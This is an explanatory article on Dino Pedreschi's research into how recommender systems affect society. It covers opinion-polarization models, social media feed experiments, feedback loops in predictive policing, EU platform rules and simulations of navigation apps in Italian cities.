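# Dino Pedreschi on social AI and the effects of recommender systems on society

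## Recommenders and polarization: the 2018 opinion model and the later evidence

Dino Pedreschi is a computer scientist at the University of Pisa who studies what happens to a society when many people take suggestions from AI systems. He argues that suggestions useful to each person can together produce unintended effects, such as political division, congested roads and markets dominated by a few products. In 2023, he and his co-authors proposed a new field of research to study these effects.

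Most of the systems Pedreschi has in mind are recommenders. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (2024), Pappalardo, Ferragina, Pedreschi and colleagues define a recommender as an algorithm that suggests items or offers solutions based on users' preferences or requests. This broad definition covers the ranking of a social media feed, the product suggestions in an online shop, the route on a navigation app and the answer from a chatbot.

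Suppose someone watches three cooking videos on a video site. The company trains its recommender on her viewing record and everyone else's, and the recommender then puts more cooking videos on her front page. She picks from what is in front of her, so she watches more of them. The company then trains the recommender again (retraining) on newer records, which now include choices that its own suggestions influenced. This cycle is called the feedback loop. Its strength depends partly on the adoption rate, the share of users or choices that follow the recommender, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

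Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describe the usual hypothesis about the feedback loop in politics, which is that users engage with posts that match their politics, and the feed algorithm counts that engagement as a positive signal and shows them more of the same. Three terms for the result are often confused. In a filter bubble, one person sees mostly what fits her existing preferences or beliefs. An echo chamber is an environment that reinforces the opinions of a group. Polarization is a sharp separation of people into groups by opinion or belief. It is a systemic outcome, so nobody could detect it by looking at a single user. Pappalardo and colleagues count at least twelve definitions of polarization in the literature.

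Recommenders may also concentrate people on the same products or roads. Researchers often measure this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all shares are equal and close to 1 when one item takes nearly everything. For example, four items bought once each give 0, while four items bought 0, 0, 0 and 4 times give 0.75. (In the second case, the average gap in purchases between two items drawn at random, repeats allowed, is 1.5, and dividing that by 2, which is twice the mean, gives 0.75.) The Gini coefficient doesn't measure polarization, since two hostile camps of equal size would score 0.

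### The opinion model

Pedreschi's work on polarization includes a simulation he wrote with Alina Sîrbu, Fosca Giannotti and János Kertész. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization* (Sîrbu et al., 2018) builds on an older model by Deffuant and colleagues, in which people influence one another only if they already roughly agree. Each person holds an opinion between 0 and 1. At each step the computer draws two people at random. If their opinions differ by no more than a tolerance ε, both move to the midpoint; otherwise neither moves. With ε = 0.3, people at 0.4 and 0.6 both move to 0.5, while people at 0.2 and 0.6 stay where they are. Opinions eventually settle into clusters. The number of large clusters is roughly 1/(2ε), rounded down, and once ε passes about 0.3 everybody ends up in one.

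Sîrbu and colleagues changed only the way in which people meet. The computer still draws the first person, i, at random. It then picks the partner, j, with a probability that falls with the distance d between their opinions:

p(j) = d(i,j)^(−γ) / Σ d(i,k)^(−γ), where the sum runs over everyone except i.

The exponent γ is the strength of the bias, a stand-in for a platform that steers people towards the like-minded. Take a person with just three possible partners, at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4:

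| Bias | Partner at 0.1 | Partner at 0.2 | Partner at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| γ = 1 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| γ = 2 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

At γ = 0 this is the old model. At γ = 2 the nearest partner is sixteen times as likely as the farthest.

The team simulated 500 people with opinions spread evenly at the start, and averaged 85 runs for each setting. They weighted clusters by size, so two equal halves count as 2 and an 80/20 split as about 1.5. At ε = 0.35, the unbiased model reaches consensus, but with the bias, consensus starts to break up at a γ of about 1.3. At ε = 0.32, it starts to break up before γ = 1, and at γ = 1.6 there are nearly two clusters on average. At ε = 0.2, where the population splits in two even without the bias, the bias moves the number of clusters towards three.

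Agreement also takes much longer to reach. At ε = 0.4, where people do eventually agree, the number of meetings needed grows roughly as e to the power γ^3.4, a factor of about fifty between γ = 1 and γ = 1.6. This happens because people keep meeting those who already agree with them, and such meetings change next to nothing. Sîrbu and colleagues treat any distance below 0.0001 as 0.0001 to avoid dividing by zero, so at γ = 1.6 a person is about 63,000 times as likely to meet a given individual who shares her opinion exactly as a given individual who stands 0.1 away. The slowdown persists even at ε = 1, where everyone will listen to anyone, and Sîrbu and colleagues conclude that in practice consensus would never arrive. That conclusion goes a little far, because a meeting in the model has no length in days or hours and the number of meetings cannot be converted into real time.

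*Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019), the version published in the journal PLOS ONE, averages 100 runs and gives the same thresholds. It also separates fragmentation from polarization, which the preprint had conflated. Fragmentation is now the number of clusters, and polarization is the average distance between two people's opinions. Both rise with γ.

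"Amplifies" here means that a higher γ leaves more disagreement at the end than a run without bias would. Disagreement still falls in every run, whatever the bias. To explain the slowdown, Sîrbu and colleagues prove that the total distance between all pairs of people shrinks with every meeting that changes an opinion. Since people only ever move to a midpoint, nobody can finish with a more extreme view than the most extreme one at the start. The model therefore describes a population that fails to come together and can't explain radicalization.

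The model also leaves out most of what makes up a platform. The simulated people write no posts and have no network of friends, so anyone can meet anyone. No recommender is trained or retrained. Instead, the modeller sets a fixed value of γ that applies to everyone, as if the adoption rate were 1. The model includes the feedback loop only in a limited sense, in that people's opinions affect whom they meet and those meetings change their opinions.

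Sîrbu and colleagues acknowledge a more awkward assumption in their model, that contact either brings people's opinions closer together or has no effect. They note that if arguing with an opponent pushes people further apart, a feed that keeps opponents away from each other could help consensus. The direction of the model's result therefore depends on its assumption about how people respond to disagreement.

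### Networks, mass media and attempts to use real data

Friendship networks were the easiest of the omissions to repair. Pansanella, Rossetti and Milli (2022), in *From mean-field to complex topologies*, ran the model with 250 people on a random network, on a network where a few people have very many contacts, and on networks with four communities. Up to a γ of about 1.4, the network made little difference. Beyond that, the population split into tens of small clusters, with more clusters where contacts were sparse, though community structure reduced the effect. Some of this may be an artefact, because the runs stopped after 100,000 rounds, while the original allowed ten million, and clusters that would have merged later had no time to do so. The average distance between opinions differed little between a population with three clusters and one with eighty, so by the 2019 definitions the population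 became much more fragmented but not much more polarized.

*Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments* (Pansanella, Sîrbu and colleagues, 2023) extends the model by adding media outlets that broadcast a fixed opinion. A single extremist outlet can draw an entire tolerant population (ε = 0.5) to its opinion. A recommender's bias then partly protects the population by keeping some people out of the outlet's reach, which lets an opposing cluster survive. Even a moderate outlet can leave small extremist groups behind, because it quickly gathers the people within its range, who then lose contact with those further out.

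The same team applied the model to data from an Italian Twitter controversy during the EURO2020 football tournament over players who took the knee in support of Black Lives Matter. In the early matches, the users were in two echo chambers, one for kneeling and one against. From the quarter-finals on, the same users mostly clustered in favour, and polarization appeared to have fallen. Pansanella and colleagues estimated each user's tolerance from the data and started the simulation from the early network. The run that came closest to the later state had an outlet in favour of kneeling and a γ of 1.5, and in it the bias fragmented opinion while reducing polarization. This is only a partial step towards fitting the model, because the bias was not estimated from data. We also cannot tell from one episode whether Twitter's recommender contributed to the shift.

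Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, used more data and asked a narrower question. In discussions on Reddit and Twitter, they compared each user's actual contacts, meaning the people the user replied to or followed, with the contacts in randomly rewired networks. Actual contacts held a narrower range of opinions than chance would produce, by about 0.6 standard deviations in the two reply networks. The clustering was stronger among people who followed one another than among those who only replied. This fits the idea of a limited tolerance for differing opinions, but they measured who interacts with whom and did not model how opinions change.

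People choose similar company even without a recommender, so a narrow circle of contacts is not evidence of one either. *Positive algorithmic bias cannot stop fragmentation in homophilic networks* (Blex and Yasseri, 2020) argues that a mild preference for similar contacts leads to complete separation with no recommender at all, and that a platform cannot prevent this by rewiring ties towards unlike people. The proof looks doubtful, because in its set-up the preference weakens as a person's unlike contacts disappear, which should leave some of those contacts in place. Even if the theorem fails, people's own preferences could still explain narrow circles, and none of the work on the Pisa model rules this out.

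### What feeds show, what users believe and how divided they become

Experiments on real platforms can separate the effect of the recommender from the effect of users' own choices. But they measure three different outcomes (what people see, what they come to believe, and how divided the population becomes), and a result on one does not settle the others.

There is good evidence that ranking affects what people see. Huszár and colleagues compared personalized and reverse-chronological Twitter feeds among nearly two million users over several years. According to Pappalardo and colleagues' summary, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left, but did not favour the far left or far right over moderates. This differs from the bias in the Pisa model, which shows each person her own side. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*,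 Milli and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking favoured partisan tweets and tweets hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations compared with a chronological feed. The tweets it selected also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, though this was a reaction to tweets they had just read.

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) comes closest to measuring γ. For 51 far-left participants, Twitter amplified messages from far-left friends by about 22% and reduced those from right-leaning accounts by about 11%. The boost faded with political distance, as the model assumes. If the right-leaning accounts are four times as far away as the far-left ones, a γ of about 0.2 would produce this difference, whereas consensus at ε = 0.35 breaks up only once γ reaches 1.3. The conversion is crude,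 the sample is tiny and the margin of error on the 11% includes zero. Still, the estimate gives no reason to think that real feeds reach the range where the model's population splits.

Other exposure studies disagree. According to Pappalardo and colleagues, a study by González-Bailón and colleagues of political news among 208 million Facebook users during the 2020 US election found that algorithmic curation made filter bubbles worse, whereas an earlier study of 10 million Facebook users put more weight on people's own choices. At a Dutch newspaper, Möller and colleagues found that ordinary recommenders preserved the variety of topics, and that personalized recommenders that learn from similar readers produced the most variety.

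The best-known experiments suggest that changing people's feeds does not change their political beliefs. During the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics alter the feeds of consenting users, and the results came out in 2023. Guess and colleagues compared chronological with personalized feeds on Facebook and Instagram. The chronological feed reduced engagement, but over three months it had no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or other major attitudes. In a companion experiment, they removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Users saw less political news and knew less about politics, but their attitudes did not change. Nyhan and colleagues reduced the like-minded content shown to more than 20,000 Facebook users and found no change in the polarization of beliefs. In an experiment with 7,851 people on an imitation of YouTube, slanted recommendations changed what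 people watched but did not change their opinions.

Experiments that switch an algorithm off study people who have already used it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of switching it on. In the summer of 2023 they assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one changed no political attitudes, just as on Facebook. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted opinions on policy and current events towards conservative positions, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. People who made this switch were, for instance, 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities.

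Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in whom users followed. The algorithm showed users more conservative activists, some users began to follow them, and those accounts would stay in their feeds even without the algorithm. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not. This is part of the feedback loop on a live platform, since suggestions changed users' choices and those choices changed their later feeds, although through follows rather than retraining. The explanation is plausible but not conclusive, because only 24% of participants used the chronological feed beforehand, and people who deliberately choose it may react differently to a change.

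Gauthier and colleagues found no effect, in either direction, on users' hostility toward the other party. Political scientists call this hostility affective polarization and often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The shift in opinions seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. It deserves a follow-up with a larger sample, because if it held, the parties would drift apart on policy without liking each other any less.

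Deliberately re-ranking a feed can change how people feel about the other party. Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that rearranged the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week in 2024. A language model scored political posts for eight kinds of antidemocratic or hostile content, and the extension moved posts with at least four of them. Cutting exposure to such posts by 91% warmed feelings towards the other party by 2.1 degrees on the feeling thermometer, and increasing exposure cooled them by 2.5 degrees. This is consistent with the null result on X, because a chronological feed also has plenty of hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile content affects these feelings, but they did not show that X's ranking is worse than no ranking.

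*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest and longest such test, altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Five alternative rankings promoted constructive posts, posts with appeal across party lines, or reliable news. Pooled, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees, roughly the amount it grows in two and a half years on the long-run American trend. The effect on the full index was 0.027 standard deviations, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance in a study with ten main outcomes. Only two of the five rankings had a significant effect on their own, and support for partisan violence did not change. Time on X rose slightly, so a calmer feed need not drive users away, but users also reported somewhat worse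 experiences.

All these experiments change the feeds of scattered individuals while everyone else's stay the same, but Pedreschi's claim is about what happens when everyone's feed changes. Stray and colleagues say their design cannot capture the knock-on effects of a platform-wide change. They expect such a change to do more, because less hostile users share less hostile posts and because politicians and journalists would adapt to the new ranking. Pappalardo and colleagues add that people in a control group are still affected indirectly by recommendations through the users around them, which can distort the comparison. A null result for individuals therefore neither refutes nor supports a claim about the whole population, the level at which the EU's Digital Services Act asks very large platforms to assess their risks.

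The claim that recommenders polarize society has not been proven. The 2018 model shows that steering people strongly enough towards the like-minded could keep a population divided, if contact does bring people's opinions closer together. Nobody has shown that any platform steers people that strongly. Feeds do change what people see, and X's feed changed some of what its users believed, but no experiment described here found that a platform's own ranking left people with a lasting dislike of the other side.

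## The Social AI proposal of 2023 and its revision as human-AI coevolution

Polarization is only one of the effects that concern Pedreschi. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) made the general argument in *Social AI and the Challenges of the Human-AI Ecosystem*, a preprint they later rewrote and renamed *Human-AI Coevolution*. They proposed a field called Social AI to study human-AI ecosystems, which are settings such as social media, online retail or city traffic where many people and AI systems influence one another. The field would combine AI with network science (the study of connections between people or things) and complexity science (the study of systems whose behaviour is hard to predict from their parts).

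They start from the fact that people use recommenders because the suggestions are good for them. But people share roads, markets and public debate, so one person's choice affects everyone else's options. The recommender also learns from choices it has already influenced. Recommenders can therefore harm the group even if every system works as intended and nobody means any harm.

Suppose 100 drivers cross a town each morning. The road through the centre takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every ten cars on it, and the ring road always takes 20. A navigation app that picks each driver's fastest route will send all 100 through the centre, since that is never slower than the ring road, and everyone will take 20 minutes. If the app sent half of them round the ring road, those drivers would still take 20 minutes and the rest would take 15.

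Nobody would lose by this, but it would be hard for the app to maintain. A driver on the ring road could cut her trip to about 15 minutes by ignoring the app or installing a competitor's. Pedreschi and colleagues therefore want designers to balance the individual's goals, the collective's goals and the sustainability of the platform, which has to keep its users and stay in business. They don't say how much weight each should have. For collective goals, they point to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and leave society to choose among the 169 targets.

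They compare managing such ecosystems to macroeconomic policy. A central bank that raises interest rates changes how much a country borrows without telling any household what to buy. The field is still far from this kind of management, because central banks have decades of statistics on borrowing and prices, while nobody outside the platforms has comparable records of recommendations.

Their hopeful example is Polis, an online forum that civic technologists and the government have used in Taiwan. Participants vote on one another's short statements but cannot reply to them. The software groups people by how they vote and highlights statements that win support in several groups. But people come to Polis to settle a policy question, so we can infer little from its success there about feeds that people open for entertainment. On those feeds, the alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues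 tested had only small effects.

The 2023 paper ends with four open questions: how to describe these ecosystems mathematically, how AI affects individual and collective goals, how to design AI that balances those goals with the platform's, and how to make people aware of the collective effects. Pedreschi and colleagues also worry that recommenders amplify what is already popular. They suggest adding variety, for instance by varying routes at random or offering something slightly worse than the predicted best.

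### What changed in the revision

The field became "Coevolution AI" in an intermediate draft and human-AI coevolution in the published paper. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the feedback loop at the centre. The sociologist Emanuele Ferragina joined as third author, and much of the new material concerns politics and economics. The paper has seventeen authors, but its contribution statement credits nine of them only with "validation".

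Librarians and television advertisements also recommended things, so Pedreschi and colleagues explain what is new by listing five properties that AI has magnified. These are pervasiveness (recommenders are on every platform), persuasiveness (they fit their suggestions to the person), traceability (platforms record both the suggestion and the choice), speed (companies can retrain them quickly with little human oversight), and complexity (huge numbers of users and products interact). Persuasiveness has the weakest support. Pedreschi and colleagues infer it from how accurately recommenders capture people's preferences, but a recommender that predicts a choice well may only be guessing what the person would have chosen anyway.

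The revision also sorts outcomes into four levels. In a bookshop, the individual level would cover the variety of one reader's purchases, and the item level would cover the sales of one book. The model level covers the recommender, for example whether it suggests fewer titles after each retraining. The systemic level covers the whole market. The levels are useful because an outcome can rise at one level and fall at another, as when each reader's purchases become more varied but purchases across the market become less varied.

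The most political addition is the phrase "means of recommendation", adapted from Marx. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that a few companies own the platforms that make most recommendations and tune them for profit, so their owners can shape individual choices and, through those, society. They compare this with the enclosures, in which landowners privatized land that villagers had used in common. They want political intervention to spread the means of recommendation across many smaller companies and society at large.

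The journal version drops Polis, the macroeconomic analogy and the four questions, and it no longer includes the platform's sustainability as a goal to balance against the others. In 2023 the company's need to make money was a constraint on any solution, while in the journal version its ownership is part of the problem. Without Polis, the revision has no real case of AI serving a collective goal, although Pedreschi and colleagues still maintain that coevolution can have good results.

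### A loop that feeds on its own data

The clearest example of a feedback loop in the revision comes from policing. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled software that decides each day which of two districts an officer should patrol. In their model, an urn holds red and black balls, one colour for each district. The software draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching district. If she finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour, which makes a patrol there more likely next time, but it gets no data from the district she did not visit.

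Suppose she would find a crime on 10% of her visits to one district and 11% to the other. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would split about 48 to 52, but Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the model sends practically every patrol to the second district. If the crime rates are equal, the model settles on a split that depends on the starting balls and early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely.

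They then simulated two districts of Oakland, California. The first had 609 past incidents on record and an estimated 3.69 incidents of drug use a day, and the second had 379 and 2.82. Based on the estimated drug use, the first district should get 56.7% of patrols, but in the simulation it got 100%.

They propose discarding some of the data. If 90% of patrols go to district A and 10% to district B, officers will find nine times as much crime in A, even if the two districts have the same crime rate. The software should therefore ignore 90% of the crimes that patrols find in A and 10% of those they find in B. Each district then contributes 0.09 times its crime rate (0.9 × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B). With this filter, the simulated patrols settled near the correct shares. The filter also worked in simulations of PredPol, a commercial program, though the predictions stayed noisy.

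In this correction, Ensign and colleagues changed only which crimes the software learned from, but Pedreschi and colleagues misdescribe it as making the police less likely to visit a district as data about it come in. The difference matters because filtering the crimes works only if one knows how likely each patrol was, and outsiders rarely know how likely a commercial recommender was to show each item.

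Data from outside the feedback loop also help. Residents report crimes whether or not the police are nearby, and if those reports count as much as police discoveries, the formula in the paper gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 57%. All of this assumes that police discoveries and residents' reports reflect the true crime rate, and Ensign and colleagues concede considerable evidence against that.

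A more accurate recommender could still have the same problem. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a mathematical study by Jiang and colleagues in which a perfectly accurate recommender quickly narrowed its users' interests. Randomness in users' choices and a growing pool of items slowed the narrowing.

### How researchers study recommenders

Few studies follow a feedback loop through several rounds. Pedreschi and colleagues sort the existing studies by whether the data come from real users or from a simulation, and by whether the researchers compared groups that received different recommendations.

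| | Controlled (groups get different recommendations) | Observational (no such comparison) |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Twitter's comparison of personalized and chronological feeds | The study of political news among 10 million Facebook users |
| Simulated | Milan traffic with different shares of drivers following an app | Models of opinion like the one from 2018 |

Controlled studies of real users provide the best evidence of cause and effect, but researchers usually need a company's permission to run them. Simulations are cheap and repeatable, and they let a researcher set any adoption rate, but their assumptions may exclude effects the researcher didn't expect.

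Even good data from platforms usually show only what people chose, not what the platform had suggested to them, so a researcher can't distinguish a change in taste from a change in what was on offer. Pedreschi and colleagues ask for three records at every round of the loop: what the platform recommended, how users reacted, and how the company retrained the model on those reactions. A researcher could then check, for example, whether the variety of purchases shrinks after each retraining.

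The grid comes from the same group's survey of recommender studies. Pappalardo and colleagues collected 144 articles by searching four databases by keyword and going through the relevant journals and bibliographies, and they asked two senior scholars to check the selection. Two people read each article independently and classified its methods and outcomes, and a team settled disagreements. The survey is qualitative, so it sorts findings without combining them into an average effect.

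The findings conflict on many questions, including the effects of YouTube's recommendations. Ribeiro and colleagues followed recommendations across 349 political channels and found a path from milder to more extreme content. Ledwich and Zaitsev studied 800 channels and found that YouTube favoured mainstream and neutral ones. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 fake accounts and found filter bubbles, especially for right-leaning users, whereas Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied the browsing histories of 310,000 real users and found little sign of radicalization. Pappalardo and colleagues attribute the conflicts to differences in data, platforms and methods. Some of these studies also measure different things, since fake accounts show what YouTube recommends, while browsing histories record what people choose to watch.

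Pappalardo and colleagues write in the survey that polarization emerges consistently in all studies and platforms, but none of the five controlled studies they list under polarization found a significant overall effect. They also classify a laboratory experiment as observational, though it looks like a controlled study by their own definition. In that experiment, Cho and colleagues manipulated the YouTube search and viewing histories of 108 students.

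### How much follows from the loop

Choices that a recommender has influenced are a biased guide to what people would have chosen without it. If a company feeds those choices back into training without correcting for that bias, it may mistake its own influence for demand.

Whether this harms anyone depends on the setting. The 100 drivers lost time because they all followed the same kind of advice, although the app learned nothing. A loop can also correct itself, as when an app detects that the centre is jammed and sends the next drivers elsewhere. In a later study, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots that imitated real YouTube users. They found that when a user with strong political views began to watch moderate videos, the recommendations became moderate too after about 30 videos. This is the most serious empirical objection to the pessimistic reading, because the recommender learned from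 the user and helped him leave his filter bubble.

Tipping points, at which a small change in the use of AI suddenly transforms society, are still conjecture. The support for them comes from abstract models such as the one in *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition* (Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey, 2022), which is adapted from the physics of magnets. Each agent, human or artificial, holds one of two opinions, and all agents influence one another in pairs and in threes. In the simplest case, where agents are identical and influence one another only in threes, opinion stays evenly split until the strength of that influence reaches about 2.02, then jumps to about 97% on one side. With two kinds of agents, a tiny change in the share of AI can cause a similar jump, but only at certain parameter values, and in one of the cases studied the share of AI made no difference.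 Contucci and colleagues call this type of model oversimplified, and they did not estimate its parameters from data.

Pedreschi and colleagues also suggest that small changes in recommenders or in people's behaviour could have large effects in the long run, "a sort of 'butterfly effect'". The phrase comes from chaos theory and fits poorly with their hope of steering society towards better outcomes, since nobody can predict where a small correction to a chaotic system will lead. Small changes have a milder effect in the policing model. When the two districts have equal crime rates, early chance events determine how the patrols split, but the filter brings them back to an even division.

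The call to redistribute ownership is a political judgement. Ownership matters because owners decide what a recommender optimizes and who may see the data. But a police department can run a harmful feedback loop without any profit motive. Five small navigation apps would send the 100 drivers through the centre just as one large app does, and the large app could at least divide them among routes. Pedreschi and colleagues themselves expect the problems to persist on decentralized platforms.

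Their attack on methodological individualism, the practice of explaining social outcomes by the behaviour of individuals, is less convincing. They argue that recommenders designed on this basis may neglect the common good, but this confuses a way of explaining society with a goal for engineers. The 2018 opinion model, a good example of what the field can do, itself derives a group outcome from simple rules for individuals.

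A rival programme, set out by Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, treats AI systems as participants that cooperate and compete with people. It relies on evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population. In one experiment they cite, a few bots that behaved randomly helped groups of people to coordinate, and in some models a small fraction of bots that always cooperate is enough to keep cooperation stable. They also propose to model firms, users and regulators as players in a game, which could turn the dispute about ownership into questions that researchers can test. Their approach seems better suited than the Pisa loop to AI agents that act on someone's behalf, because the loop assumes a person who chooses among suggestions. However, it is no closer to real data, and Han and colleagues acknowledge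 that the existing models are highly stylized.

### Access to platforms and the marking of AI content

In 2023 Pedreschi and colleagues complained that only the platforms could run proper experiments on their recommenders and that they rarely published the results. In 2021 he had already co-written, with Alistair Knott and others, a proposal for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, under which outside researchers would study the effects of social media recommenders in collaboration with the companies. The 2025 paper goes further and suggests software interfaces through which outsiders could change a recommender's settings and compare groups of users. It also proposes that governments encourage platforms to evaluate the effects of their feedback loops, much as governments do for pollution and the side effects of drugs.

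The EU has adopted part of this agenda. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks every year, including those from their recommenders, and take steps to reduce them. When Pedreschi and colleagues finished their revision in 2024, they still found it unclear how researchers would get access to platforms. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for non-public data on systemic risks, and if the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data. In principle this could include what a platform recommended and how users reacted. But the law gives researchers no right to alter a recommender, so controlled experiments still require the company's cooperation or a workaround, such as a browser extension that re-ranks the feed.

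Pedreschi has had a more direct part in the EU's rules on AI-generated content, as one of two vice-chairs of the working group on marking and detection for the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Its aim is to prevent deception and strengthen public trust, according to the University of Pisa's *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1*. The code is voluntary, as Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, noted in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The legal duties behind it, which include clearly labelling deepfakes, took effect on 2 August 2026. That month, Uuk's *The Watermarking Era* (2026) reported that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text written by its Claude models.

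Marks of this kind could also help with the feedback loop. Generative models tend to deteriorate when companies retrain them on too much generated material. A reliable mark would let companies filter it out, much as Ensign and colleagues filtered the crime records.

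## Traffic and venues: what simulations of cities found, 2023 to 2026

Traffic is the main case study of the 2023 paper, and Pedreschi and colleagues introduce it with Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. In 2017, navigation apps repeatedly sent drivers from congested highways through Leonia's narrow, hilly streets. On some days residents couldn't get out of their driveways. The police closed 60 streets at rush hour to everyone except residents and people who worked there, which took most of the town off the apps' routes.

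Leonia shows that apps can move a traffic jam to a place that had none. We can't tell from it whether drivers as a whole lost time, because the highway may have moved faster without the cars that left it. Finding out would require comparing the same rush hour with and without the apps, which only a simulation allows.

Pedreschi and colleagues reported a preliminary simulation of about 15,000 cars in the centre of Milan. Some cars followed a commercial navigation service. The others took a randomly altered version of the fastest route, to imitate the imperfect choices of human drivers. The city's total CO2 emissions rose as more cars followed the service.

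Cornacchia, Bohm and colleagues, including Pedreschi, reported in *How routing strategies impact urban emissions* (2022) that emissions were worst when either all the cars or none of them followed the app, and lower when about half did. Emissions therefore fell as the share of users rose from none to about half, and increased only beyond that point. The 2023 paper cites this study for its result but mentions only the harm.

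### The three-city study

Pedreschi also signed the fuller study that followed. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. A revised version appeared in the journal *Nature Communications* in 2026. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took GPS records of private cars (2 to 5% of registered vehicles), divided each city into squares of one square kilometre, and estimated how many trips people make between each pair of squares.
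2. They asked Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom (fastest, shortest and eco-friendly) for a route for each trip.
3. For each service, they picked a share of the cars at random to follow its routes, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. For every other car, the computer multiplied the travel time of each road by a random number between 1 and 5 and then looked for the fastest route. A two-minute street could count as anything from two to ten minutes, so two drivers making the same trip might go different ways.
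4. They ran all the cars through SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator in which cars queue at lights and slow down in congestion. SUMO estimates each car's CO2 from its speed and acceleration.
5. They repeated every setting ten times, with different cars following the service each time.

They then counted the road segments that at least one car had used, which they call route diversity. At low adoption rates this number rose by about 1% at most. It fell once adoption passed a threshold somewhere between 25% and 50%. The table gives the results for heavy traffic when everyone follows the service, compared with when nobody does.

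| City | Road segments used | CO2 per car |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12 to 14% fewer | Lower, though the saving is largest at 70 to 80% adoption |
| Milan | 4 to 7% fewer | 19 to 22% lower with Google Maps and TomTom, with smaller savings for Bing and Mapbox |
| Rome | 10 to 14% fewer | Higher with Bing (9.1%), Mapbox (4.6%), Google Maps (2.2%) and TomTom's fastest route (0.5%) |

This seriously qualifies the 2023 result. In Milan, where the original experiment was run, emissions did not rise steadily with adoption for any of the six services. With Google Maps and TomTom, emissions were lowest when everybody followed the app. The 2023 warning fits Rome better. Emissions there were lowest at an adoption rate between 20% and 70%, depending on the service, and the average saving at that point was only 3.3%. In light traffic, the services mostly reduced emissions in all three cities, although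 three services raised them slightly in Rome.

Cornacchia and colleagues attribute the difference to the roads the services send people onto. In Milan, these are major roads with little traffic. In Florence, much of the traffic moves to one moderately busy road, which eventually fills up. In Rome, it moves to roads that are already crowded.

They tested part of this explanation on an artificial city, a grid of identical streets. When all the cars made the same trip, more adoption meant fewer routes, but emissions kept falling. When they added a second stream of cars that crossed the first in the middle of the grid, emissions stopped falling at high adoption. So drivers can crowd onto fewer roads without raising emissions, as long as their routes don't interfere with one another. This experiment is better evidence than the strong correlation they report between lost routes and shrinking savings,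 which could arise simply because both depend on the adoption rate.

The distribution of emissions is more informative than the number of segments used, which counts a side street that one car used as much as a motorway. Between no adoption and full adoption, the share of CO2 emitted on highways and other high-capacity roads, which make up about 6% of the network, rose from 18% to 36% in Florence, from 10% to 26% in Milan and from 26% to 34% in Rome. People who live beside those roads would breathe more of the pollution even in a city where total emissions fall.

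This is nearly the opposite of what happened in Leonia, where the apps sent cars off the highway and into the town. The simulation could hardly have reproduced the Leonia diversions, because Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic and could not react to jams as they formed.

For the same reason, the study tests crowding but not the full feedback loop. It involves no retraining, and the routes stay the same however congested they become. Cornacchia and colleagues expect a feedback loop to make the concentration worse, so they say their results are probably an underestimate. Their expectation is a guess, since a loop that reacts to jams could also spread the traffic out, or repeat what happened in Leonia.

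The size of the savings also depends on how badly people choose routes without an app, which is an assumption in the simulation. If real drivers know their city better than the simulated ones do, the 20% saving in Milan is too high. The results were similar when the random factor went up to 3 or 7 instead of 5, but all three versions assume the same kind of error.

### Google's own simulation

Google researchers used a more realistic starting point in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Cabannes and colleagues, 2021). They also used SUMO, but based the unaided routes on trips that people in Salt Lake City had actually made. They then assigned some of the cars, roughly matching the number of drivers who had asked Google Maps for directions, to the fastest route at the time of departure. Those cars saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their CO2. Among the cars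 whose route changed, the savings were 12.5% and 3.4%.

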